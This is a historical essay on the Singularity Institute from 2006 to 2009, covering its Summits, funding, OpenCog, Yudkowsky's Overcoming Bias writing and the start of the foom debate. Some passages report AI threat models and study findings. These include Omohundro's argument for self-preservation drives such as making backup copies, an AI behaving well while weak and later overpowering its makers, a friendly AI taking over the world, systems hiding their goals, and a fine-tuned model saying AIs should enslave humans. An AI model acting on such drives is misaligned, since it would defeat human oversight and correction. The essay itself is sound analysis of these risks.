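# The Singularity Institute, 2006 to 2009: Summits, Overcoming Bias and new leadership

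## The institute under Tyler Emerson: money, Summits and OpenCog, 2006 to 2008

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit concerned with the safety of AI smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old self-taught writer on AI, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

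The founders wanted to bring about superhuman AI quickly, and in 2001 the institute began work on a programming language, Flare, to help build it. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed wiki chronology, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Building one quickly was then no longer obviously good. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, and in February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it concentrated on the dangers of superhuman AI.

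Yudkowsky wanted what he called Friendly AI, a powerful AI whose goals are, and remain, good for humanity. Keeping the goals good was much of the difficulty, because he expected such a system to rewrite itself. In a short introduction to the subject, Yudkowsky (2007) described his own research as the stability of goals in self-modifying AI. His expectation drew on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity would design better machines, which would design better ones again. He called the first of them "the last invention that man need ever make", in a passage that runamock, a contributor to the technology site Slashdot, reposted for the institute's 2007 conference.

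People used the word "Singularity" in different senses. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, heard Yudkowsky sort them into three schools and summarised these in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge meant a point beyond which nobody can picture the future, because minds far above our own will shape it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil meant the result of exponential growth in information technology, which he expected to transform human life before 2050. The third school meant Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky said the three ideas supported one another, but none implied or required the others. They also raised different worries. In Kurzweil's version, people add computer intelligence to themselves until they are the superintelligence, whereas in Good's version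 a machine can become superintelligent without us, and the outcome then depends on its goals.

### Emerson and the donors

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the institute's followers that it needed an executive director. The institute announced Tyler Emerson's appointment in March 2004, and he stayed until early 2009. Under Emerson the institute did more outreach. It started a blog and an interview series in 2007, released an introductory video, and took on its first summer interns in 2008. Until 2006 its statement of purpose to the tax authorities read "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 the statement also included supporting new research and fostering a research community around safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to learn and reason across most domains.

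The money for this came largely from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and the institute raised the full amount. He joined its board of advisors six days before the campaign closed. The donations and Thiel's match together came to about twice the institute's reported balance at the start of 2006. That balance was $95,105, up from about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the institute's tax filings by an unaffiliated prospective donor. It was $70,179 less than the previous year's accounts implied, and the analyst attributed the gap to about $72,000 of programme spending in 2005 that the accounts had apparently not included in full.

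In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Together these gifts came to $323,000, most of the year's public support. The analyst had expected many small donations from futurism enthusiasts but found "a heavy reliance on major donor support". Thiel's gift alone would have covered that year's conference, which cost $101,577. Losing any one of the three donors would have cut the institute's large gifts by between 23 and 39 percent.

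Steadier income allowed steadier employment. Yudkowsky had lived on research grants from the institute between 2002 and 2005, and from 2006 its key officers drew salaries. Total pay for officers jumped in 2006 and then declined, although Yudkowsky's base salary rose by a fifth in 2008. The institute also spent more than it took in that year, for the only time between 2002 and 2009. *SIAI* explains that the institute was spending a surplus from 2007, which is plausible given the large gifts it received that year. The deficit does not suggest that the institute was in trouble, but it had not found a source of income that could replace its patrons.

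### Stanford, May 2006

Emerson's main project was the Singularity Summit, a public conference that the institute founded with Kurzweil and Thiel. The first took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. The university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about people and computers, hosted it, and entry was free. The co-sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website and the drug company United Therapeutics. Thiel and Emerson moderated.

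Yudkowsky (2006) circulated the press release a month ahead in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* and urged people to reserve quickly. Kurzweil's publicist reported that more than 1,800 seats were filled and another 1,000 people were on the waiting list, in a post that Fight Aging! reproduced in *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. Publicists have reason to overstate such numbers, but there was clearly demand for the event.

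The release defined the Singularity as the hypothesised creation of superintelligence, but a paragraph later it quoted Kurzweil, who described it as a period of very rapid change. He forecast that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough for a judge to take it for a person. In his talk, he asked whether the change would come gradually or abruptly. Much of what bloggers recorded from the talk was about medicine and wealth. They reported that he predicted nanotechnology that could make almost any product cheaply and, within 15 years, a gain of one year in life expectancy for every year that passed.

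The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about existential risks, which threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to the transcript in IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he measured a risk by how many people it affects, how badly it affects each of them, and how probable it is. On that scale, even a small chance of a disaster that reaches everyone deserves attention. Yudkowsky talked about the intelligence explosion and how people might shape it for humanity's benefit. Tom Abate quoted him in a San Francisco Chronicle preview, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, as saying that superintelligence could be "very, very good if we get it right" and equally bad if not. The Chronicle also called the event a coming-out party for transhumanism, the movement that wants technology to extend human abilities and lifespans.

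Two of the invited speakers were skeptics. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, showed cartoons he had drawn to criticize Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their minds to computers, as the photo blog post *short attention span theater* (2006) records. But he also told the audience that the idea raised profound questions, even if it seemed wild, and that it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists to ignore them. The institute quoted those words in its publicity the next year. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who appeared from Maine as a life-size 3D projection, objected to the aim itself. He said that people should aim to live rather than to live forever, and that they were less happy than 50 years earlier. The blogger whose notes preserve this argument thought it a shallow platitude, so the original may have been stronger than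 the notes suggest.

The audience seems to have liked the doubters. One blogger in the Fight Aging! roundup complained that the loudest applause went to "those with the most reactionary views". Dick Lepre, a writer on macroeconomics who came as an enthusiast, said on Daily Kos that the fears of speakers and audience had stunned him. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), by a more sceptical attendee, judged Hofstadter's call for rigour the best point of the day and found little science in the rest. Both Lepre and this sceptic admired Sebastian Thrun, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, who hardly mentioned the Singularity and described the robot car with which his team had won a 132-mile desert race the year before.

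Three days before the event, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a sharper criticism. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) objected that nobody on the programme would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He wanted such regulation to rest on a broad public movement, like the one for consumer safety, and wanted treaties to govern intelligent weapons. He noted that Kurzweil doubted any technical safeguard could hold a greater intelligence, and he thought Yudkowsky saw the dangers clearly but had contempt for regulation. He understood the institute's plan was to create the first AI itself, a friendly one that would "take over the world before governments have time to react", which he thought very unlikely to happen. This is an opponent's paraphrase of the plan, but Hibbard had identified a real gap in the programme.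 A conference about a potentially very powerful technology had left out regulation, the usual way societies restrain technologies. Hibbard suggested James Hughes, director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as the obvious person to fill the gap.

### San Francisco, September 2007

Hughes was scheduled to speak again the following year. The second Summit was held on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, under the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". Emerson (2007) explained its purpose in the invitation, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. He said that only a small group of scientists understood the central issues and that the discussion had to widen during a "crucial window of opportunity". Thiel, again the master of ceremonies, acknowledged in the same release that people had misused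 the term "AI" and that the field had a record of disappointments, but he thought that anyone who saw nothing important going on was living in a fantasy.

A ticket cost $50 and included two lunches and a reception. *SIAI* dates the first registration fees to 2008, but it also records Summit income from 2007 onward, which fits Emerson's price. Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, told Chronicle readers to expect more than 700 people, and Bailey counted about 600. If all 600 had paid, tickets would have brought in $30,000, less than a third of the weekend's cost.

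Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, gave the opening keynote. He called it "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", rejecting the idea of a single sudden break. According to Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, the talk was largely about how robots from iRobot and MIT were advancing the technologies involved. Brooks expected people to change as much as machines. "We and our world won't be us anymore," he said, according to a news report copied in the blog post *I think I saw this movie* (2007).

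Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress is accelerating. Global economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century, he said, and average life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil answered by video link that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, he said, while a far more capable iMac now cost $1,149. He thus defended a narrower claim about computers, but left open whether faster computers speed up everything else, as his larger forecasts required. Norvig also gave an example of a prediction that proved too cautious. In a 1986 novel set some 1,500 years in the future, Arthur C. Clarke imagined an archive of a few billion pages that one reader at a time could search in tens of seconds, which Google had outdone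 within 20 years.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, gave the talk closest to the institute's own concerns. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI that keeps improving itself will come to act like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, which always picks whatever best serves its goals. Whatever those goals are, he said, such an agent will have four drives that help it achieve them: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. An AI that no longer exists cannot pursue its goals, so it will protect itself with backup copies and alliances. More resources serve almost any goal, so it will seek them, and people may already be using those resources. As a remedy, Omohundro proposed teaching AIs humanity's highest values, such as compassion and love of beauty. His argument doesn't depend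 on the machine having malice or human-like emotions, so it avoids the usual complaint that fear of AI comes from films. Its weak point is the premise that real systems will converge on that kind of rationality.

J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on machine conscience, explained why fixed rules would not achieve the same thing. He asked how the Code of Hammurabi would have dealt with the collapse of Enron, and recommended giving AIs a conscience that could extend old principles to new cases. Yudkowsky made the related point that an AI that faithfully kept the ancient Greeks' values would have vetoed a civilisation that abolished slavery. Hughes suggested treating advanced AI like nuclear weapons and perhaps letting only governments own it, so Hibbard's missing argument was now made on stage. Bailey was not persuaded, because governments could misuse AI too and someone might always build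 it in secret. He ended by hoping that the institute would make a friendly AI first.

Forecasts differed widely. Peter Voss, head of Adaptive A.I., thought human-level AI was almost certain within ten years and quite likely within five, but it had not arrived by 2017. The press covered the event as a curiosity. AP's *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007) reported that hundreds of "Silicon Valley techies and scientists" discussed machines that would alter what it means to be human, and NPR broadcast a piece on AI that December.

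### San Jose, October 2008

The third Summit was a one-day event in San Jose on 25 October 2008, now funded by sponsorship as well as ticket sales. More of its speakers came from established industry than before. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, spoke on Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Kurzweil's case for cheap machine intelligence depends on a trend like this continuing. Dharmendra Modha presented IBM's research under the heading of whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer copy of a particular human brain. Hofstadter had attacked a similar idea with cartoons two years earlier. Vinge discussed the Singularity with the television reporter Bob Pisani.

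The organisers also gave a slot to a sceptic, the science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil, with Glenn Zorpette of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum taking part. Horgan, who had written for the magazine's special issue on the Singularity that June, objected that neuroscientists were still far from understanding how brains produce minds. Faster chips do not solve that problem, because a designer who wants to copy the brain has to know what to copy. They matter more if AI can be built without closely copying the brain, as Good's argument allows.

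Press interest centred on Intel's Rattner. The Inquirer, a British technology site, headlined Wendy Grossman's report "Intel's Rattner says the machines will get us in the end". The institute's own concern had become hard to find on the programme. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists 15 recorded talks and discussions for 2008, on subjects from personal genomics to robots and unemployment. Yudkowsky gave none of them, though he had spoken twice in 2007, and no title mentions Friendly AI or existential risk.

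This breadth attracted prominent speakers but also blurred what the institute believed. Horgan's online interview with Yudkowsky in 2008 went badly because Horgan took him for a disciple of Kurzweil, as Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The charity evaluator GiveWell raised a related doubt in a conversation with the institute's staff, published by Open Philanthropy (2011). GiveWell's interviewer said that many impressive people spoke at the Summits, but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. The programmes support his point, since Norvig came to question a forecast and Rattner to talk about chips.

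### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

One speaker in San Jose, Ben Goertzel, did hold an office at the institute. An AI researcher and founder of the company Novamente, he had become the institute's director of research in 2007. He was optimistic that AI could be made safe and that it would advance quickly. His 2007 talk was titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". He planned to put self-improving AI characters, as babies or pets, into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where human players would teach and socialise them. Bailey pointed out that such a baby might acquire a superhuman intellect while it still had the moral stability of a teenage boy.

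In 2008 Goertzel launched OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The institute gave it a grant, and Novamente donated software and designs it had developed between 2001 and 2007. The design stored knowledge in one large network and combined several methods for working on it. It used probabilistic logic to draw uncertain conclusions, an evolutionary procedure to breed small programs and keep the ones that worked, and a system of artificial currency to allocate computing time among parts of the network. Goertzel thought general intelligence would emerge when parts too narrow to produce it alone worked together. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to write open-source software, funded 11 interns on the project that summer.

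Yudkowsky wanted to understand how a self-modifying AI could keep its goals fixed before anyone built one, while Goertzel, the institute's director of research, was recruiting students to help build one in the open. After Emerson left in early 2009, the institute gave OpenCog less emphasis, and Goertzel gave up his post in 2010. That October he published an essay against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably bring about the end of humanity. He wrote that he had found no rigorous argument for this and that he expected a sound theory of AI ethics to come out of experiments with early AGI systems. Yudkowsky's position implies that the more informative experiments would also be the more dangerous ones.

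Yudkowsky later played down the connection. When a critic called Goertzel a former researcher at the institute, he replied that Goertzel had never drawn a salary there and had long opposed its ideas, and that Emerson had once thought one of Goertzel's projects worth funding. Reminded of Goertzel's title, he said he was willing to call it "a mistake on Tyler Emerson's part". According to another comment from inside the institute, critics had complained that it wrote no code and that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials, so it took on OpenCog and a professor, but its credibility hardly changed. By that account, the appointment was institute policy. Goertzel still had the title when he spoke at the October 2009 Summit, months after Emerson had left.

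## Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning, values and AI risk, 2006 to early 2009

In November 2006, Yudkowsky joined the economist Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and others in launching Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make in forming beliefs. The blog was part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, according to a notice from the week of the launch, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006). Hanson wrote in his opening statement that people are prone to overconfidence and wishful thinking, and to believing that they have already corrected for both. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* lists 21 early contributors, but according to Overcoming Bias' *About*, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

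Hanson taught at George Mason University in Virginia. His faculty page, *Robin D. Hanson*, also lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He had helped develop prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Senators denounced one of his projects in 2003. Hanson thought the denunciation had helped him win tenure in 2005, which left him free to blog. Yudkowsky's first post, on 22 November, compared rationality to a martial art. According to the summary in LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias*, he argued that people could train their minds as they train their muscles.

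In an April 2003 update to the institute's followers, described by Timelines, Yudkowsky had explained how writing about rationality would help its AI work. He needed "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. A recruitment page from the same year, quoted in jefftk's *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, was aimed at "the best True Hackers we can find" and included a joke that a doctorate in AI might be worse than useless. After several years of failing to get other people involved, he concluded that they could not follow his advanced arguments until someone had taught them the basics. MIRI now counts the posts as field-building. Overcoming Bias states that none of its supporting organisations paid anyone to blog, but the institute paid Yudkowsky a salary, and on his own website he asked readers who found his rationality essays useful to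 donate to the institute.

### Two chapters on catastrophe

Yudkowsky had already written about both subjects in a pair of chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Timelines dates the writing to 2005, and Oxford University Press published the book in 2008. When he circulated the drafts, Yudkowsky advised people to read the chapter on bias before the one on AI (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Two draft papers*).

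In his chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) observes that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if it happens it will probably be by mistake. He then reviews experiments on how people misjudge danger. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Nobody remembers an extinction, so people may underrate the chance of one in the same way. Added detail can also make a scenario seem more likely. One group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break, although two events can never be more probable together than one of them alone.

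People's concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the size of a harm. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, people would pay only four times as much to remove a risk from drinking water when the risk was 600 times greater. Yudkowsky thought that people enter a "separate magisterium" when they think about extinction, where someone who would never hurt a child may say that humanity perhaps doesn't deserve to survive.

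The chapter also gives evidence, only mildly encouraging, that learning about biases helps people reason better. In one experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer. The answer fell outside those ranges 34 percent of the time before training and 19 percent after it, when it should have done so only 2 percent of the time. In a mock negligence case, jurors who knew that a flood had happened found the city negligent 57 percent of the time, and 56 percent when they were told to guard against hindsight. Yudkowsky also warned that "the one whom you must watch above all is yourself", because someone who knows about biases can use that knowledge to dismiss any unwelcome argument.

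He called this research "settled science", which overstated how reliable psychology's findings were. When Klein and colleagues repeated 13 classic and contemporary effects in many laboratories in 2014, anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, replicated very well, but two experiments on priming, in which a passing cue is supposed to shift people's attitudes, did not.

Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), applies the same approach to a subject with almost no data. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) explained why people picture AI as humanlike. Suppose an organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. Only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten, so evolution can build complicated machinery only from genes that nearly everyone shares. Human brains are therefore much alike, and people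 predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. They do the same with machines. In an experiment by Barrett and Keil, people heard stories about a computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth, but when they retold them, they often described the computer as being in one place and doing one thing at a time.

Yudkowsky thought that the range of possible AIs was far wider than the range of living things, so anyone who tried to predict what an AI would do by imagining themselves in its place would get it wrong. Engineers avoid having to predict arbitrary machines by choosing designs they understand. A bridge-builder, for example, does not have to work out how much weight an arbitrary heap of steel will carry. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would instead accumulate algorithms without understanding why they worked, and would trust the resulting AI to be friendly only because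 they hoped it would be.

Yudkowsky expected such a mistake to become apparent suddenly. He compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission set off slightly more than one further fission. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement produces about 1,700 in all before the process dies out. At 1.0006, the process can continue without limit. A tiny design change could therefore turn a machine that stalls into one that improves rapidly. The failure could also be final, because a machine that behaved well while it was weak might behave differently once it could overpower its makers, and they would have no second attempt. Like Omohundro, he thought this would require no malice. The reactor comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible, but it doesn't show that each improvement would keep leading to more than one other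 on average. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) covers this kind of question.

The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on AI by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, came out in December 2009 and was the first to mention Friendly AI. In a section on the risks of AI, it cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. Russell and Norvig describe the task as designing checks and balances, and utility functions that stay friendly as the system changes. They took his view seriously in a book that trained many of the field's students, but the passage is short, comes near the end and does not endorse his forecast.

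### The Sequences on reasoning

Yudkowsky wrote his blog posts in linked series that readers came to call the Sequences. He finished them in April 2009, after moving to a new site, LessWrong, and the institute published them as a book in 2015. In October 2008, a reader who had been going through the archives described the blog's purpose as "self-help and social change" (nameandnature, 2008).

An early post, "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", argues that a belief should give its holder specific expectations. Two people may argue about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, yet both expect a recorder left there to pick up the same vibrations, so they disagree only about the word "sound". A student who learns that a novelist is "post-utopian" may be worse off, because he can repeat the label in an exam without expecting anything different from the novels.

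Yudkowsky argued that a good explanation has to rule something out. In "Fake Explanations" a physics teacher shows her students a metal plate beside a radiator. The side nearer the radiator is cooler, and the students suggest that heat conduction might be responsible. The teacher had turned the plate round before they came in. The students would have offered "heat conduction" just as readily if the near side had been warmer, so the words explain nothing. Yudkowsky wanted them to notice their confusion and suspect that something they had assumed was false.

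"Conservation of Expected Evidence" (2007) makes the same point with probabilities. Suppose that an investor is 60 percent confident that a company is honest and is waiting for an audit. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the audit will be clean, which would raise her confidence to 70 percent. Her present confidence has to equal the average of her possible future ones, each weighted by its probability:

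0.6 = (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × *x*)

The first product is 0.56. The remaining 0.04 must come from the 20 percent chance of a bad audit, so *x* is 0.2. The likely small gain in confidence (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) balances the unlikely large loss (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). If she expected the audit to raise her confidence on average, she should raise it now.

Yudkowsky's historical example was Earl Warren, California's attorney general in 1942, who supported the internment of Japanese Americans. When someone pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren replied that its absence was the most ominous sign of all. But if sabotage would have been evidence of a hidden network, its absence had to be at least weak evidence against one.

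In a January 2008 post listed in LessWrong's *2008 Articles*, Yudkowsky argues that 0 and 1 are not really probabilities. Expressed as odds, 50 percent is 1 to 1, 99 percent is 99 to 1, and 99.99 percent is 9,999 to 1. Complete certainty would require infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence can produce.

Other posts deal with motive. In "The Bottom Line", one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B hires a clever man to argue that the diamond is in his box. The man writes that conclusion at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above it with reasons. Nothing he adds can make the conclusion more likely to be true, because the owner's fee determined what he would conclude. Yudkowsky advised readers to watch for the same thing in themselves, for example in the urge to stop looking once they find a welcome answer. Most of this material was not new, since it drew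 on standard probability theory and other people's experiments. Yudkowsky added the arrangement, the examples and an insistence that readers apply it to their own beliefs.

### The view he gave up

In the autumn of 2008 Yudkowsky examined his own earlier reasoning in a group of autobiographical posts called "Coming of Age". In the late 1990s he had reasoned that life either has a meaning or has none. If it had none, nobody would lose anything by building a superintelligence. If it had one, a superintelligence would be better placed than people to discover what was right, and would then do it. He had concluded that, either way, the best plan was to build one as fast as possible.

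The mistake was in the words "will do it", because Yudkowsky had assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind that knew what was right would want to act on it. After founding the institute in 2000, he began to consider, as a precaution, what a machine should do if there were no such morality for it to find. This precaution gradually became the main part of his plan. By his account, he came to see a mind as a physical process that steers the future towards some target. In his view, intelligence makes a mind better at steering but does not determine the target. In the bias chapter, he recalled that AI had once given him "not the least anxiety" because he expected the largest benefits from it. He now used this as an example of people assuming that whatever is good must also be safe.

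*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes Yudkowsky's later fear that, if he had had the skill and money to carry out his first plan, he might have killed everyone despite his good intentions. A plan can be fatal even when there is a good argument that it is the best one available. These posts are recollections written to teach a lesson, but the institute's early work on speeding up AI supports their general account.

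### Why he thought human values hard to specify

Yudkowsky argued against the abandoned belief in "No Universally Compelling Arguments" (June 2008). For any argument and any machine it persuades, an engineer could in principle build another machine that is the same up to the last step and then does the opposite. He also argued that there are about two to the power of a trillion possible programs a trillion bits long, so a claim about all possible minds has an enormous number of chances to be false. Even a valid logical argument can fail to persuade, since one could build a machine that accepts the premises and never draws the conclusion. So a good argument for kindness will persuade a machine only if its makers have built it to respond to arguments of that sort.

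This shows what is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that training produces some kinds of minds far more often than others, so counting the possible bad minds is a poor way to estimate the odds of getting one.

If the machine will not find the right goal by itself, someone has to provide it. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that repeatedly resets time until a chosen result occurs. A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he sets the device to get her as far from the building as possible. The device, which has no mind or malice, produces a gas main explosion that throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and he could keep adding conditions without covering everything he cares about. A human rescuer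 would need none of these instructions, because the rescuer already shares the man's values.

One obvious remedy is to let the machine learn from examples. Bill Hibbard, who later criticised the first Summit, had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language and then to promote it. Yudkowsky replied that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine equally well, in a passage that Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard thought the scenario contradicted itself, since a system clever enough to take over the world could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

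"Magical Categories" (2008) continues the argument by retelling a story, probably a legend, about a neural network that the army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network classified the test photographs perfectly but failed in use, because the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise clouds. Any set of examples fits many rules. People fail to notice this with a category such as "happy person" because they use their own values to judge which cases belong, and they expect the machine to draw the boundary in the same place.

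"Value is Fragile" (January 2009) argues that a machine with most of the right values would not be good enough. A machine with every human value except the one behind boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, and people would regard that future as almost worthless. Losing one part of human values can therefore destroy far more than a proportionate share of what is good. The boredom example is convincing, but it is a single case chosen to make the point. Whether most small errors would do as much damage depends on which value is wrong and whether people can still correct the machine.

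Yudkowsky also tried to describe what a good future would contain in a series on Fun Theory, which he completed that month. He thought that traditional utopias sounded dull because writers had removed every problem and put nothing in its place. People would still need difficult things to do, with results that mattered, and enough novelty to keep learning. They should use their bodies and senses, see their lives get better over time, and steer those lives themselves. A benevolent machine that did everything for them would take that control away, as would living alongside beings so superior that human effort no longer counted. Friends and lovers should have lives of their own, rather than being made to please someone. Parts of the list plainly reflect his own taste, but it supports his claim that no single quantity, such as pleasure, captures what people want.

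### Objections to the metaethics

In "The Meaning of Right" (2008), Yudkowsky argued that "right" refers to a particular standard, roughly the one that people's present values would lead them to if they knew more and thought longer. On this view, a pill that made everyone want to murder would not make murder right, because the word, as people use it now, refers to the standard they had before the pill. He illustrated the view with imaginary aliens who care only about arranging pebbles in heaps of certain sizes. The sizes are prime numbers, though the aliens do not know this. Some are sure that any sufficiently intelligent machine would build correct heaps.

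Critics have long objected that similar theories imply that people who seem to disagree about morality do not. If a human and a pebble-sorter each use "should" for their own standard, they are talking about different things. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made this objection in the early 1990s. They imagined a twin Earth whose people use moral words much as we do but for a different property. It seems natural to say that the two peoples disagree about what is right. Yudkowsky could accept that he and the pebble-sorters do not disagree. The same conclusion is harder to accept about two humans, and he relied on the shared human psychology described in his AI chapter to keep their standards close.

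Joe Carlsmith examined this weakness in a 2021 essay on idealised values. There are many ways to imagine someone knowing more and thinking longer, and they may lead to different values, with no way to determine which is right. A moral realist can raise a different objection, that a sound argument is still sound when it fails to move some minds, just as a bad student doesn't refute arithmetic. That may well be correct, but it gives little comfort about AI, because even if there are moral facts, a machine could know them and remain indifferent.

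### What language models changed

Hibbard's objection returned in a stronger form once language models could discuss ethics sensibly. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 could already judge most everyday outcomes about as well as a reasonable person, and would know that using an explosion to throw someone's mother out of a building doesn't count as rescuing her. He claimed that the institute's writers had treated it as very hard to produce any usable function that scores outcomes by human values, and that developers now more or less had one. He didn't accuse the institute of believing that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

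Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into a machine's knowledge is different from getting them into its preferences, and that he had always meant the preferences. He also added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that a superintelligence would of course understand human wishes, and that the Outcome Pump was not an AI. In *The Value Loading Problem*, an essay for the website Edge, Yudkowsky (2015) had already described the difficulty as one of loading values.

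His reply fits the 2007 post well, since the man in that post has no way to put everything he cares about into the device. It fits "Magical Categories" less well. "Magical Categories" is largely about how hard it is for a machine to learn the intended category from examples, and language models have learned such categories better than a reader of the post would have expected. Barnett therefore has a point about that part of the argument, but whether a machine that knows what people value would also pursue it is still an open question.

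A February 2025 experiment bears on that step. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. A little training had thus changed the model's behavior across many subjects, though presumably not its knowledge of what people value. Yudkowsky said that he would not have predicted this, and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that training had tied good qualities together inside the model. If so, teaching a model some of them may also teach it the others.

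Yudkowsky remained pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September, he and Nate Soares argued that training gives developers little control over the goals a system ends up with. Their main comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People now understand this and still use contraception. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect what they are making and change the training when they dislike the result. The comparison is therefore weaker for a system they can still inspect and correct than for one that has learned to hide its goals.

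## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate on how fast AI would improve, late 2008

Yudkowsky's warnings depended in large part on the idea that one machine might get so far ahead of everyone else that its goals would determine the future. Robin Hanson, his fellow blogger on Overcoming Bias, thought this very unlikely. From 12 November 2008 until mid-December, they argued on the blog about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Such a leap is known as a hard takeoff, or "foom".

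Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that someone should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. By "fast", Yudkowsky meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

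### Tools that improve tools

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool. Its staff have found a set of tools that can each help improve the others, and they plan to repeat this cycle many times. They will keep the main improvements to themselves until their costs are low enough for them to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools, but that bursts of such mutual improvement usually die out. He said only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

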